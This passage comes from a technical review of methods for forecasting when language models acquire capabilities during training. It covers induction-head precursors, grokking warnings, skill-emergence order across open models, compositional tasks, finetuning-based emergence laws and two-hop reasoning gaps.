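Howe forecast that induction would appear 975 steps after the warning, and used 15 of the runs to measure how far off this forecast typically was. This gave an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, which should contain about 90% of new cases. It contained all of the other 15 runs. The 30 runs gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so without the warning, an interval covering all of them would have been 1,750 steps wide, nearly six times the width of Howe's.

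Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training any new models. In the first blind test, with a wider network and less repetition in the data, the interval contained all 10 runs. In the second, with a new artificial language of the same type, it contained 9 of 10. Both results exceeded the pass mark of 7.

Public models show the same order but can't be used to test the forecast. In seven series of checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families, the previous-token score always passed its threshold first. At 1 billion tokens, for example, OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 but no advantage yet on repeated sequences. These checkpoints give better evidence of the order than those in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which were more widely spaced. But the next OLMo 2 checkpoint that Howe used was at 21 billion tokens, so the length of the lead is unknown.

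### When the component is useful for something else

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction. Howe trained ten on the same language without any repetition and gave five others only one layer. The warning never fired in any of these runs. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061.

Howe had expected the head to form in those runs anyway. It didn't form, because the next token depended only on the current one, so looking one token further back did not improve the model's predictions. The language was therefore part of the reason there were no false alarms.

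Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even without induction. In ten runs that could not develop induction, the warning fired every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Coordination posed the same false-alarm problem in the burglary example.

The corrected rule predicted induction only when the same test showed both a previous-token score above the threshold and an early, partial improvement at copying repeated sequences. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In ten runs that did gain induction in the harder language, it correctly ranked when they would do so, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

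However, the second signal is the first trace of the composite capability itself, so the repaired rule no longer relies on a prerequisite alone. It would not help with a capability whose early stages don't show in behaviour. It's also unclear why the rule works so well. In the first language, the early improvement at copying had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the date of induction, so it was useless for timing. In the harder language, the previous-token score tends to pass its threshold early, so the timing of the combined warning was probably set by the copying signal. Which signal predicts the date may depend on the training data.

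Across the whole project, Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate rule in 33 blocked runs. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The fixed delay of 975 steps held in two blind tests but failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, made the gap between the warning and induction 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The delay had held in the blind tests because using a wider network and a new language happened not to change the overall timescale.

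Howe looked back over 80 runs and found that the warning came at a median of 0.843 of the time to induction (range 0.739 to 0.898). Induction therefore takes about 1.19 times as long to appear as the warning, and Howe set the interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times.

Suppose that the warning comes at step 5,400 in a run with the original settings, and at step 12,000 in a run with half the learning rate. The two rules give these forecasts:

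| Warning at step | Fixed delay | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 | 6,375 (6,225 to 6,525) | 6,426 (5,994 to 7,344) |
| 12,000 | 12,975 (12,825 to 13,125) | 14,280 (13,320 to 16,320) |

If the gap in the slower run is 2.27 times 975 steps, induction appears at about step 14,200. The fixed rule's forecast is off by more than 1,000 steps, while the proportional rule's is nearly exact.

Howe had found the proportion after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. In a third blind test with a new learning rate, the interval contained the actual multipliers of all five runs, which were between 1.16 and 1.23.

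The proportional rule gives up precision for robustness. In the first row of the table, its interval is 1,350 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest of the original 30 runs. With those settings, the rule adds little to knowing when other seeds gained induction. It is useful mainly for runs whose timescale is unfamiliar. The five multipliers in the third test were much closer together than the interval allowed, so a developer who could calibrate the rule on similar runs might narrow the interval considerably.

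That requires many training runs with the same settings, as well as blocked runs to measure false alarms. A company training one very large model has neither. All of Howe's forecasts concern induction in two-layer models trained on artificial languages and rely on a precursor that earlier researchers had identified. For most capabilities that worry developers, nobody knows what the equivalent of the previous-token head is.

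### Grokking and spectral warnings

Howe's forecasts were much less reliable for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but learns to handle new examples only much later. Howe studied 466 such runs, in which small transformers did modular arithmetic or simpler networks classified handwritten digits.

Forecasting worked on runs like those used to build the forecaster. On the digits, a rule that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before the network generalised. But some of its inputs, such as the overall size of the weights, were only loosely tied to what the network was learning. When Howe changed the training method so that weight size no longer tracked progress, the rule's lead collapsed. A simpler measure of what the network's internal activity represented kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps. It was more prone to false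 alarms, though, and the inputs that had suppressed them in the combined rule were the ones that failed when the training method changed.

In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule worked at a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Some of these networks had formed all the expected internal structure but never generalised. They showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising.

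A spectral probe also failed. Spectral measures describe how a network's activity or weight changes are spread over different directions, and they are attractive because they don't require knowing the components. Howe's probe at first gave a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms on fresh runs and turned out to be detecting mostly the experimenter's changes to the training method.

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derive spectral warning indicators for four kinds of sudden change in training. These indicators may well be informative, but according to Howe, the paper reports no lead times or false-alarm rates and doesn't compare them with simpler rules.

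*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does provide such figures for grokking. Its measure is 1 when a network's activity is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along a single one. In all ten main runs, the measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by 1,020 steps on average. A fitted formula for the time remaining gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead with an average error of 4.1%, but the 95% interval was 6,000 steps either way, so a single forecast could still be far off. Preventing the fall delayed grokking, which suggests the fall is more than a coincidental precursor. However, the measure also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so a warning based on it would have been false for them.

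In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), changes in the spectrum of recent weight updates preceded every observed case of grokking. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) explains why this alone is weak evidence that a signal can predict grokking. In all 179 runs that generalised, the network memorised its training examples first, and memorisation preceded grokking by longer on average than Sivasankar's measure of internal structure did. Yet memorisation doesn't show that a network is about to generalise. The structural measure also often preceded grokking, but its timing had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the time of grokking. Sivasankar withdrew an earlier claim that a version of this measure could predict when the circuit would form.

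### Waiting for the last parts to align

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes a general account of why a component's arrival could date a composite capability. On this account, the components that are useful by themselves form early. The rest must align together in one chance attempt, and getting all but one right earns nothing. Dong borrows the mathematics of crystal formation, where a stable crystal needs many molecules to come together at once. The rate at which a capability forms is

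*J* = *N* × ν × σ(*c*) × e^(−β*K*) − *D*.

Here *N* is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is the frequency of attempts. σ(*c*) depends on *c*, the share of training data that exercises the capability. *K* is the number of parts that must align, β sets how much harder each part makes it for the circuit to form, and *D* is the rate at which training destroys what has formed.

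Each additional part multiplies the expected wait by e^β. Dong estimates that β is about 0.23 in Pythia, so each additional part makes the wait 1.26 times as long. In an artificial task based on parity, each additional part made the wait at least 11 times as long. Forecasters therefore have to measure β separately for each kind of model and task.

The parity task gives the clearest evidence that learning time depends only on how many parts of a circuit are missing. Networks that already had two parts of a five-part circuit took a median of 5,412 steps to learn the other three, while networks learning a three-part circuit from scratch took 4,550. The uncertainty is wide, though. The task is also designed to give no partial credit, so the result shows what happens under that assumption, not whether the assumption holds for language models.

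Dong removed attention heads from three sizes of Pythia language models at several early checkpoints and tested seven abilities. In 32 cases, an ability depended on at least two individually necessary heads. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left it intact. If each head contributed equally, between 50% and 83% should have remained, depending on the case. Less than the predicted amount remained in all 32 cases, but only 22 met the stricter standard that Dong had set in advance.

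This test is partly circular because a head counted as necessary if removing it destroyed the ability, so the selected cases were likely to show large losses of ability. The test also measures how a finished circuit works, so training could still have rewarded the parts as they formed.

Howe's results also fit poorly with a chance alignment. If the final change had the same small probability at every training step, with an average wait of 975 steps, about a tenth of runs would gain induction within 100 steps of the warning and another tenth would take more than 2,200. Howe's waits all fell between 825 and 1,125 steps. Such regular waits look more like the steady growth of several interacting parts, which the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues suggested. Dong found regular waits in easy artificial tasks and random ones in hard tasks, so induction may be too easy for the chance account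 to apply.

In another of Dong's experiments, networks had to add up *K* earlier tokens, and Dong expected the learning time to grow steeply with *K*. Tasks with two, three and six parts took about 300, 1,738 and 962 steps. With three or more parts, the networks used a shortcut that combined only two earlier tokens, however many the task was supposed to need. This matters for any list of components, because someone waiting for a network to learn the six separate parts would have missed the shortcut. Dong withdrew the estimates based on these runs.

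### Dating induction in public models

Dong's law implies a constant ratio between when induction arrives and when the previous-token head arrives. Dong estimated this ratio at 1.241 from five Pythia models and applied it to six others. The median error was 5%, and all six forecasts were within 25%. In OLMo 1B, which has a different architecture and training data, the ratio was 1.244. Howe's multiplier of 1.19 is similar, although Howe's warning uses a much lower threshold.

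The 5% figure is less impressive than it looks. Dong dates each arrival to the step where a score reaches 0.5, estimated by interpolating between public checkpoints. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 and none in between. By Howe's measurements, the previous-token score is about 0.37 at step 512, and the induction score rises from almost nothing to 0.93 between the two checkpoints, so both arrivals fall in the same gap. Always guessing step 715 would therefore be wrong by at most about 40%. Dating the previous-token head also requires the step-1,000 checkpoint, and induction has already appeared by then.

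A second version of the test is a real forecast because it uses only the previous-token score at step 512, before induction appears. Its median error was 12.8%. But Pythia models share the same batch and context sizes, so the formula of Aoyama and colleagues would predict that induction appears at the same point in training for all of them.

Dong also found that induction preceded a more advanced skill by a longer interval. Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned to infer labels from examples in the prompt at around step 3,900, after roughly five times as many steps as induction took. The 160-million-parameter model learned this skill at about step 12,400. The 70-million-parameter model gained induction heads but never learned the skill, so treating induction as a warning would have given a false alarm for that model.

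There may be no comparable warning for the previous-token head itself. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token. As the amount of training data increases, the best solution jumps from uniform attention to copying, with no intermediate stage that could serve as a signal. With linear attention, a simplified form that omits the usual normalisation, copying develops gradually. The induction forecasts are compatible with this work, although Dong presents them as a counterexample, because they start only once the previous-token head has begun to form. The theory also compares networks trained on different amounts of data, rather than following one network through training.

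### Capabilities that miss their chance

Under Dong's equation, a capability may never form if the data rarely exercises it or if other skills have taken up the available heads. Dong tested both possibilities by training Pythia models further on ordinary text mixed with repeated passages.

None of the 12 runs with 70-million-parameter models learned induction when repeated passages made up 26% or less of the training data, but four of five did at 28%. Larger batches didn't help below the threshold, even though they contained more repeated text in total.

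In other runs, Dong withheld the repeated passages at first. Models that received the passages from the start gained induction after 506 steps on average. Those that received them after a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps took about 1,100 steps. Models trained for 3,600 steps without repetition had still not gained induction after a further 4,400 steps with it. The longest delay that still allowed induction was greater for larger models, above 6,000 steps with 160 million parameters and above 8,000 with 410 million.

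The attention heads seem to have become committed to other functions. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in six of six models, while resetting those that determine what heads copy restored it in none. Models also recovered when repeated passages made up 72% or more of the training mix. A developer who concluded that such a model could never learn induction would therefore be wrong if someone later trained it on data with enough repetition.

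Ordinary monitoring would have missed the change, because the loss on new text fell smoothly throughout the wait. Tracking the previous-token head, the known precursor, would have given a false warning, because that head kept getting stronger while the model was losing its ability to learn induction. The narrowness of the heads' attention was a better indicator. It rose by 45% during the wait and closely tracked the growing delay.

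## Simple and composite tasks in the pretraining of open language models

The induction forecasts relied on a component that researchers had already found inside the network. Researchers can also choose simple tasks, chain them into composite ones so that they know the parts in advance, and check the order in which ordinary language models learn them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with 53 simple and 38 composite tasks. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, that different models share this order, and that models never learn a composite task before its parts.

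They compared ten models from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each, from no later than the first trillion tokens of training, and put the spacing at roughly 20 billion tokens. (Twenty checkpoints over a full trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart, so the spacing was probably wider in the longer runs.)

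### From "run" to "RUNNING"

In one of the composite tasks, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING". The prompt contains a few solved examples, such as "write" followed by "WRITING", and then the new word. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, find the form "running" and put it in capitals.

Two of the simple tasks test the parts of the composite task. In one, the model must give the "-ing" form of 179 verbs, and in the other, the capital form of each of the 26 letters. In the main analysis, a task emerges at the first checkpoint where the model gets more than 80% of the answers exactly right. Under the hypothesis, neither part should emerge after the composite.

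The capitals test shows how hard it is to isolate one part of a composite task. It covers only single letters, while the composite needs capitals for a whole word, which a model handles as one or more multi-letter tokens. A model could pass the letter test and still be unable to capitalise "running". It could also learn "RUNNING" from headlines as a separate word and never produce the lower-case form as an intermediate step. Liu and colleagues allow for this by presenting the dependencies as facts about how they built the tasks, not as claims about what a model computes.

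### Composites that came before their parts

Of 76 composite cases, 54 emerged no earlier than either part, 19 emerged before one part and 3 before both. (Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composites give 76 cases.) If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, with no ties, the composite would come last in only about 25 of the 76 cases, so the parts do tend to come first.

The figure of 54 overstates how often the parts would have given a warning, because it includes ties. Some of the real gaps also arise because the success rates of independent steps multiply, so a two-part composite reaches 80% only when both parts are at about 89%.

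Some of the 22 inversions may be noise, since a few of the simple tests are very short. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the score on a 20-item test has a standard error of nine percentage points.

Others probably arise because the test of a part doesn't match what the composite requires. All three cases in which the composite preceded both parts involve the first-letter task. The test for that task uses the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites require the first letter of a single word. If sentences are harder, a model could succeed at the composite while failing the first-letter test. Liu and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it fits their task list.

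Several composites also have shortcuts:

| Composite task | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a word, then give the last letter | Afghanistan → A | Give the first letter of the original word |
| Reverse a word, then give the first letter | Afghanistan → n | Give the last letter of the original word |
| Translate into Spanish, then give the first letter | hello → h | Copy the first letter, which works whenever the two words share it |

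A later experiment suggests that such shortcuts matter. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) reused these tasks on small models and kept the 17 on which at least one model reached 80%. These include reversing a word and giving the last letter, and changing a word to lower case and giving the first letter, but not plain reversal or the first-letter test on sentences. By this selection rule, the models mastered composites without mastering the named parts, so anyone waiting for those parts to appear would have missed the composites.

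### How far models agree on the order

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks in each model by emergence point and compared the rankings. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks emerged last.

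If this order holds for the next model, a developer could use past models to predict when it will learn each task. The correlation may exaggerate the agreement between models, though, because Liu and colleagues gave all the tasks a model never learned the same date, just after the end of training. If two models learned the same half of the tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other half, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86, because the same tasks would be unlearned in both. If the unlearned share were a quarter, it would be 0.57. So a correlation of 0.81 shows that similar tasks are hard for the models, but not necessarily that they learn the rest in the same order.

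The agreement weakens when the threshold is relative to each model's own best score:

| A task emerges when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Range over 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 50% of its best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80% of its best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

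Liu and colleagues think that relative thresholds measure the wrong thing. A model that never scores above 10% on translation passes half of its best score at 5%, long before it can translate. They think a fixed threshold marks the point at which the model can do the task. That seems right for weak models, but the shared date for unlearned tasks may also contribute to the correlation under a fixed threshold. A relative threshold gives any task on which a model ever scores above zero its own date, which removes most of the ties and the correlation they produce. Comparing only the tasks that both models learned would help separate the two explanations.

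A shared order also wouldn't show that later skills depend on earlier ones, since most of these models learned from similar web text, and how often a skill appears in the data can determine when it is learned. When no part is easier or more common than another, the order may be random. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 outputs, each the parity of a different set of three input bits. The networks learned the outputs in sudden jumps, and the order varied with the random seed.

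Cheng and colleagues give some evidence on whether the order survives a change in training. Before 100 billion tokens of web text, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, in which it had to supply the next step of a derivation. Two other models started with simpler symbolic exercises, and a fourth had no such start. The logic model reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without a symbolic start, and finished at 87.4% against 77.3%. (The second model must have slipped back after passing 80%, which suggests that these averages are noisy.)

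The rank correlations between the four models' emergence orders ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. Each comparison used only 10 to 15 tasks, and each kind of training had a single run, so this is weak evidence that the order is robust. There is better evidence that the timing varies, since a developer who relied on the ordinary run's timing would have expected the skills to emerge tens of billions of tokens later than they did.

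### Function vectors and predicted learning curves

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a network's internal activity on a composite task could be used to predict how the task was learned. They used function vectors, which summarise a network's activity while it performs a task. To make a vector for the task of turning "run" into "RUNNING", they gave the model many prompts for that task, kept those it answered correctly, and averaged the activity of one layer at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For one model, they instead used the outputs of selected attention heads. Other researchers had already found that such vectors could make a model perform a task even when the prompt contained no examples.

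They then set aside one composite's learning curve and predicted it from the curves of other tasks with similar vectors. Two vectors at distance *d* have similarity exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *s* is a constant. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0. The predicted accuracy at training step *t* is a weighted sum,

w₁a₁(*t*) + w₂a₂(*t*) + w₃a₃(*t*) + …,

where each *a* is the accuracy on one of the other tasks at that same step. A method called kernel ridge regression computes the weights from the similarities, and they stay the same throughout training.

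The paper scores the predictions by R², here the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves. Averaged over 26 composites, it was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. But a correlation only measures whether two curves rise and fall together. Here is an invented case in which the prediction is always 40% of the true value:

| | First checkpoint | Second | Third | Fourth |
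|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Predicted accuracy | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

R² is 1, but the prediction is off by 0.26 on average. The model passes 50% by the third checkpoint, while the forecast stays below 50% throughout.

Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues allowed only simple tasks as the basis for the prediction:

| Model | R², all tasks | R², simple tasks only | Mean error, all tasks | Mean error, simple tasks only |
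|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.195 | 0.301 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.289 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Average of nine models | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.105 | 0.240 |

The error rose by 0.135 on average, more than doubling, while R² hardly fell and improved in two of these models. A likely cause is that composites have few close neighbours among the simple tasks. The similarities and weights would then be small, giving the predicted curve roughly the right shape but the wrong height. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, because composites share something with each other that their parts don't capture. The simple-task version is the relevant one for early warning, and its error of 24 percentage points is too large to predict when a capability will emerge.

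Even the high R² values need a baseline, because learning curves mostly rise and so almost any two of them will correlate. For example, a straight line rising from the start to the end of training has an R² of 0.75 with a curve that jumps from zero to one halfway through. The average R² over the nine models is also 0.75.

These predictions also aren't made in advance. Each one uses the other tasks' accuracy at the same training step it predicts, so predicting a whole curve requires those tasks' whole curves. The predictions also need the composite's own function vector, which is computed from prompts the model answered correctly, so a developer can't compute it for a capability the model doesn't have yet. The method therefore can't warn of a new capability, though it does show that tasks with similar internal activity have similar learning histories.

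### A trillion tokens between the parts and the whole

Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were so far apart, and ties counted as successes, that their results reveal little about the length of the lead. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) measured it for one carefully controlled composite. Each prompt defines a tiny language. "Big" might add the ending "-or" to a made-up word, "one" might add "-um", and "many" might add "-nak". The prompt shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth on a new word, such as "big many wug". The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

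OLMo-2 7B passed the thresholds for the parts and the whole at these points in training:

| Ability | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Copies the new word | 11 |
| Applies the first definition on its own | 76 |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has shown | 224 |
| Applies the second definition on its own | 338 |
| Picks the unseen combination out of four more often than chance | 1,464 |
| Writes the unseen combination in at least 15% of prompts | 3,586 |

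The model had learned every component by 338 billion tokens, more than a trillion tokens before it showed the first sign of the composite task. This is a far longer lead than the induction circuit gave. Pythia 1.4B never passed the threshold for the second definition and never learned the composite task, as one would expect if the definition is a prerequisite.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a sign that would appear closer to the point when the model learns the composite task. At each checkpoint, they blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt and measured how much its preference between the correct and the copied answer changed. Early in training, blocking the ending in the closest example had the larger effect. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, blocking the requested word ("many") came to have the larger effect. The model had started to answer the question it was asked,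 although its accuracy was still below chance.

They followed this switch in 17 training runs. In all seven runs where accuracy ended above chance, the switch first appeared before or at the checkpoint where accuracy crossed chance. It didn't last in any of the other ten, so a sustained switch raised no false alarms, but it wasn't always an early warning. In OLMo-2 13B the switch briefly reversed, and in an older OLMo model it flipped repeatedly and settled only after accuracy had begun to rise. Waiting to confirm that the switch lasts will therefore use up some of the advance warning.

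The order also depended on the prompt format. When the task used short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2 7B could write unseen combinations after 131 billion tokens, but it could not write combinations shown in the prompt until 815 billion. Someone testing with made-up words would have found no composition until more than three trillion tokens after the model could combine codes.

A long lead in ordinary pretraining can also vanish when somebody trains for the task. SmolLM2-1.7B did not learn the composite task from its normal data. Yang and colleagues continued its training, replacing 3% of the text with documents that define endings and then ask for them. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the model wrote the correct form in 56% of prompts, and by the end of the training it did so in nearly all of them. Natural text that contained definitions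 did not have this effect. The documents shared the test's format, and the improvement didn't carry over to other composition tasks, so the model learned only a narrow skill. But developers can't count on the trillion-token gap seen with web text if someone decides to teach the skill.

### Skill graphs

Liu and colleagues took their dependencies from the design of the tasks. An older paper, *Skill-It!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), measures them instead. It represents skills as a graph, in which an arrow from skill A to skill B means that training on A's data reduces the data needed to learn B. The purpose was to choose training data for a target skill, starting from a model that already had general pretraining.

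A measured arrow from A to B is better evidence of dependence than the order in which they emerge, because it comes from changing what the model learns rather than only observing it. A model may learn A first just because A is more frequent in the data, but that wouldn't make A's data useful for learning B. The arrow still only shows that A helps with B, as the pairs of bits helped with the four-bit parity, and the model might be able to learn B without A.

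*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) represents each task as a graph. Each point is an intermediate computation labelled with the skill it uses, and the links show which results feed into which. Turning "run" into "RUNNING" would be a chain of two points with different skills. Longer chains may repeat one skill or switch between several, and the hardest tasks need results from much earlier steps. The graphs don't show the order in which a model learns the skills, only the order of the computations. They could still improve a list of components by adding switching between skills and keeping track of earlier results as separate difficulties, which testing each skill in isolation would miss.

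### Prerequisites that nobody has named

All of these methods start from skills that someone thought to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting new capabilities during training as an unsolved problem. Two methods from 2025 look for structure in the training run without using a list of skills.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge and colleagues track features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable patterns in the text. They use sparse dictionary learning, which represents each state of the network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They apply one dictionary to many checkpoints to see when each feature appears and how it changes. A feature that reliably forms before a capability is a candidate prerequisite, even if nobody would have predicted that it was needed.

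Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden improvements are common during training but don't show in the average loss, much as the drop for each of the 64 parities didn't show in their average. Their method splits up the changes in loss and groups the examples that improve at the same time. A person can then read the examples in a group and try to work out what the model has just learned.

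Both methods supply candidates, but choosing among them is difficult. A dictionary may contain 30,000 features, and if 1% of them happen to appear in the right period, 300 will look like precursors in a single run. Dong's results suggest that most internal signals are poor predictors. Forecasts of induction from 200 random attention heads were off by 42.5%, no better than guessing, compared with 8.7% for the head that the circuit uses. To find the right signal, researchers would need several runs in which the capability appears, new runs to confirm the choice, and an experiment that blocks the candidate.

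The search also tends to happen after a model has already learned the ability. Baherwani and colleagues' method of copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint, for example, requires a later checkpoint that already has it. Findings from one model could help with the next, provided it builds the ability in the same way.

Scoring systematically below chance on multiple-choice tests of a capability may be an early sign of it, and checking for this requires neither a list nor a search. Dong's models scored this way before the capability appeared. In Yang and colleagues' task, a model that copies the closest example picks the wrong answer more often than one that guesses, which suggests how this can happen. A score below chance therefore shows that the model is using the prompt, though wrongly. Dong reports only a correlation, and models can presumably stay below chance permanently, as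 several of Yang and colleagues' did.

### Forecasting by finetuning, without a decomposition

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) predict when larger models will be able to do a task from a few examples in the prompt, without splitting the task into components. They finetune existing models (train them further) on examples of the whole task and base their predictions on the results. This works because finetuned models start to improve at an earlier stage of pretraining than models that are only prompted, and more finetuning data moves this point earlier still.

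They describe performance on a task as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to a value *E*, and as a rising straight line after that:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.

*E* is the emergence point, measured in loss. It depends on the number of finetuning examples *D* through what they call an emergence law,

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*.

Researchers finetune several checkpoints on different amounts of data, fit all the constants together, and then set *D*, the number of finetuning examples, to the handful in an ordinary prompt. Suppose that α is 1 and that *E*, the loss at which improvement starts, is 2.1 with 6,400 finetuning examples and 2.0 with 800. Cutting the data to an eighth lowers *E* by 0.1, so with 5 examples it should be about 1.76. A developer can then use the usual scaling laws to estimate how much compute it takes to reach that loss.

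Snell and colleagues fitted the law on checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model that performed at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With all the checkpoints, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point on all four benchmarks. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

| Benchmark | Compute needed for emergence, relative to the largest model used in the forecast |
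|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are real forecasts across models, which none of the component methods above provides, but their margin of error is wide. In a further test, Snell and colleagues predicted when models like LLaMA 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They predicted this would happen at a loss 0.15 nats below that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate of conversion, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted size by nearly a factor of three, not much less than the best lead in the table. Nobody could check the APPS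 forecast, because Meta did not release a larger model in that series. All four benchmark abilities did eventually emerge, so the experiments don't measure false alarms.

Snell and colleagues predict the next model's capabilities from the current model, but later forecasts have mostly addressed a different question. Howe and Dong both use a known internal precursor to predict when a known capability will appear, mainly within a single training run. Snell and colleagues also left open why finetuning shifts the emergence point. It might bring out a hidden ability that the model already has, or speed up learning that would have happened later. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that finetuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, which favours the first explanation.

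Yang and colleagues' results support the second, at least for their composite. When they penalised the heads responsible for copying in a small model, the correct answer did not appear, so the model still had to learn to construct it. In OLMo-2 7B's pretraining, attention switched to the requested word long before accuracy rose. When they finetuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, attention switched at the same time as accuracy rose or slightly later. Finetuning can therefore teach a composite without the warning signs that precede it in pretraining. The emergence law might still predict the right date in such a case, but only as an observed regularity, not because finetuning repeats what pretraining would do.

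Snell and colleagues expect finetuning to be less effective when a model has to combine many different skills, as agents do. Most of the capabilities that worry developers require this. The method also needs training examples of the whole task, often at least a few hundred. These are easy to get for exam questions, but for an attack on a real network, developers would have to produce the examples themselves and then train a model to carry out the attack.

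## Chained facts and combined skills: when parts and whole come apart

To answer "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to combine two facts: John Lennon sang it, and Lennon was married to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon, who links the facts, the bridge. Models often know both facts and still get the question wrong, and they can also get such questions right with no detectable trace of the bridge. This happens even though two-hop questions should be an easy case for early warning, since the decomposition is known and each hop has its own test.

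### Knowing both facts but not the answer

Press and colleagues named the first failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 models. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it answers both hops correctly on their own. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth:

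| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models do better, but the gains shrink as size increases, and the gap was no smaller in the largest Llama than in the one with 70 billion parameters. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, still had a gap. Some of the gap may come from misreading the task, because the prompts showed ten pairs, such as a book title and a year, and left the model to infer that the year was the author's birth year.

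*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions in plain words, with written reasoning turned off, and used a chain of facts only if the model could answer every hop in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt listed the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered every two-hop question. They could evidently join facts, but not reliably when they had to recall them first. A search tool that puts the facts into the prompt could therefore close much of the gap without further training.

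Joining facts from the prompt is itself a skill that models learn late. The 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested this with short prompts containing three birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else. Models scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly. When they had to combine a same-year statement with a stated birth year, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, where guessing gives 33%. Most of that advantage over guessing vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

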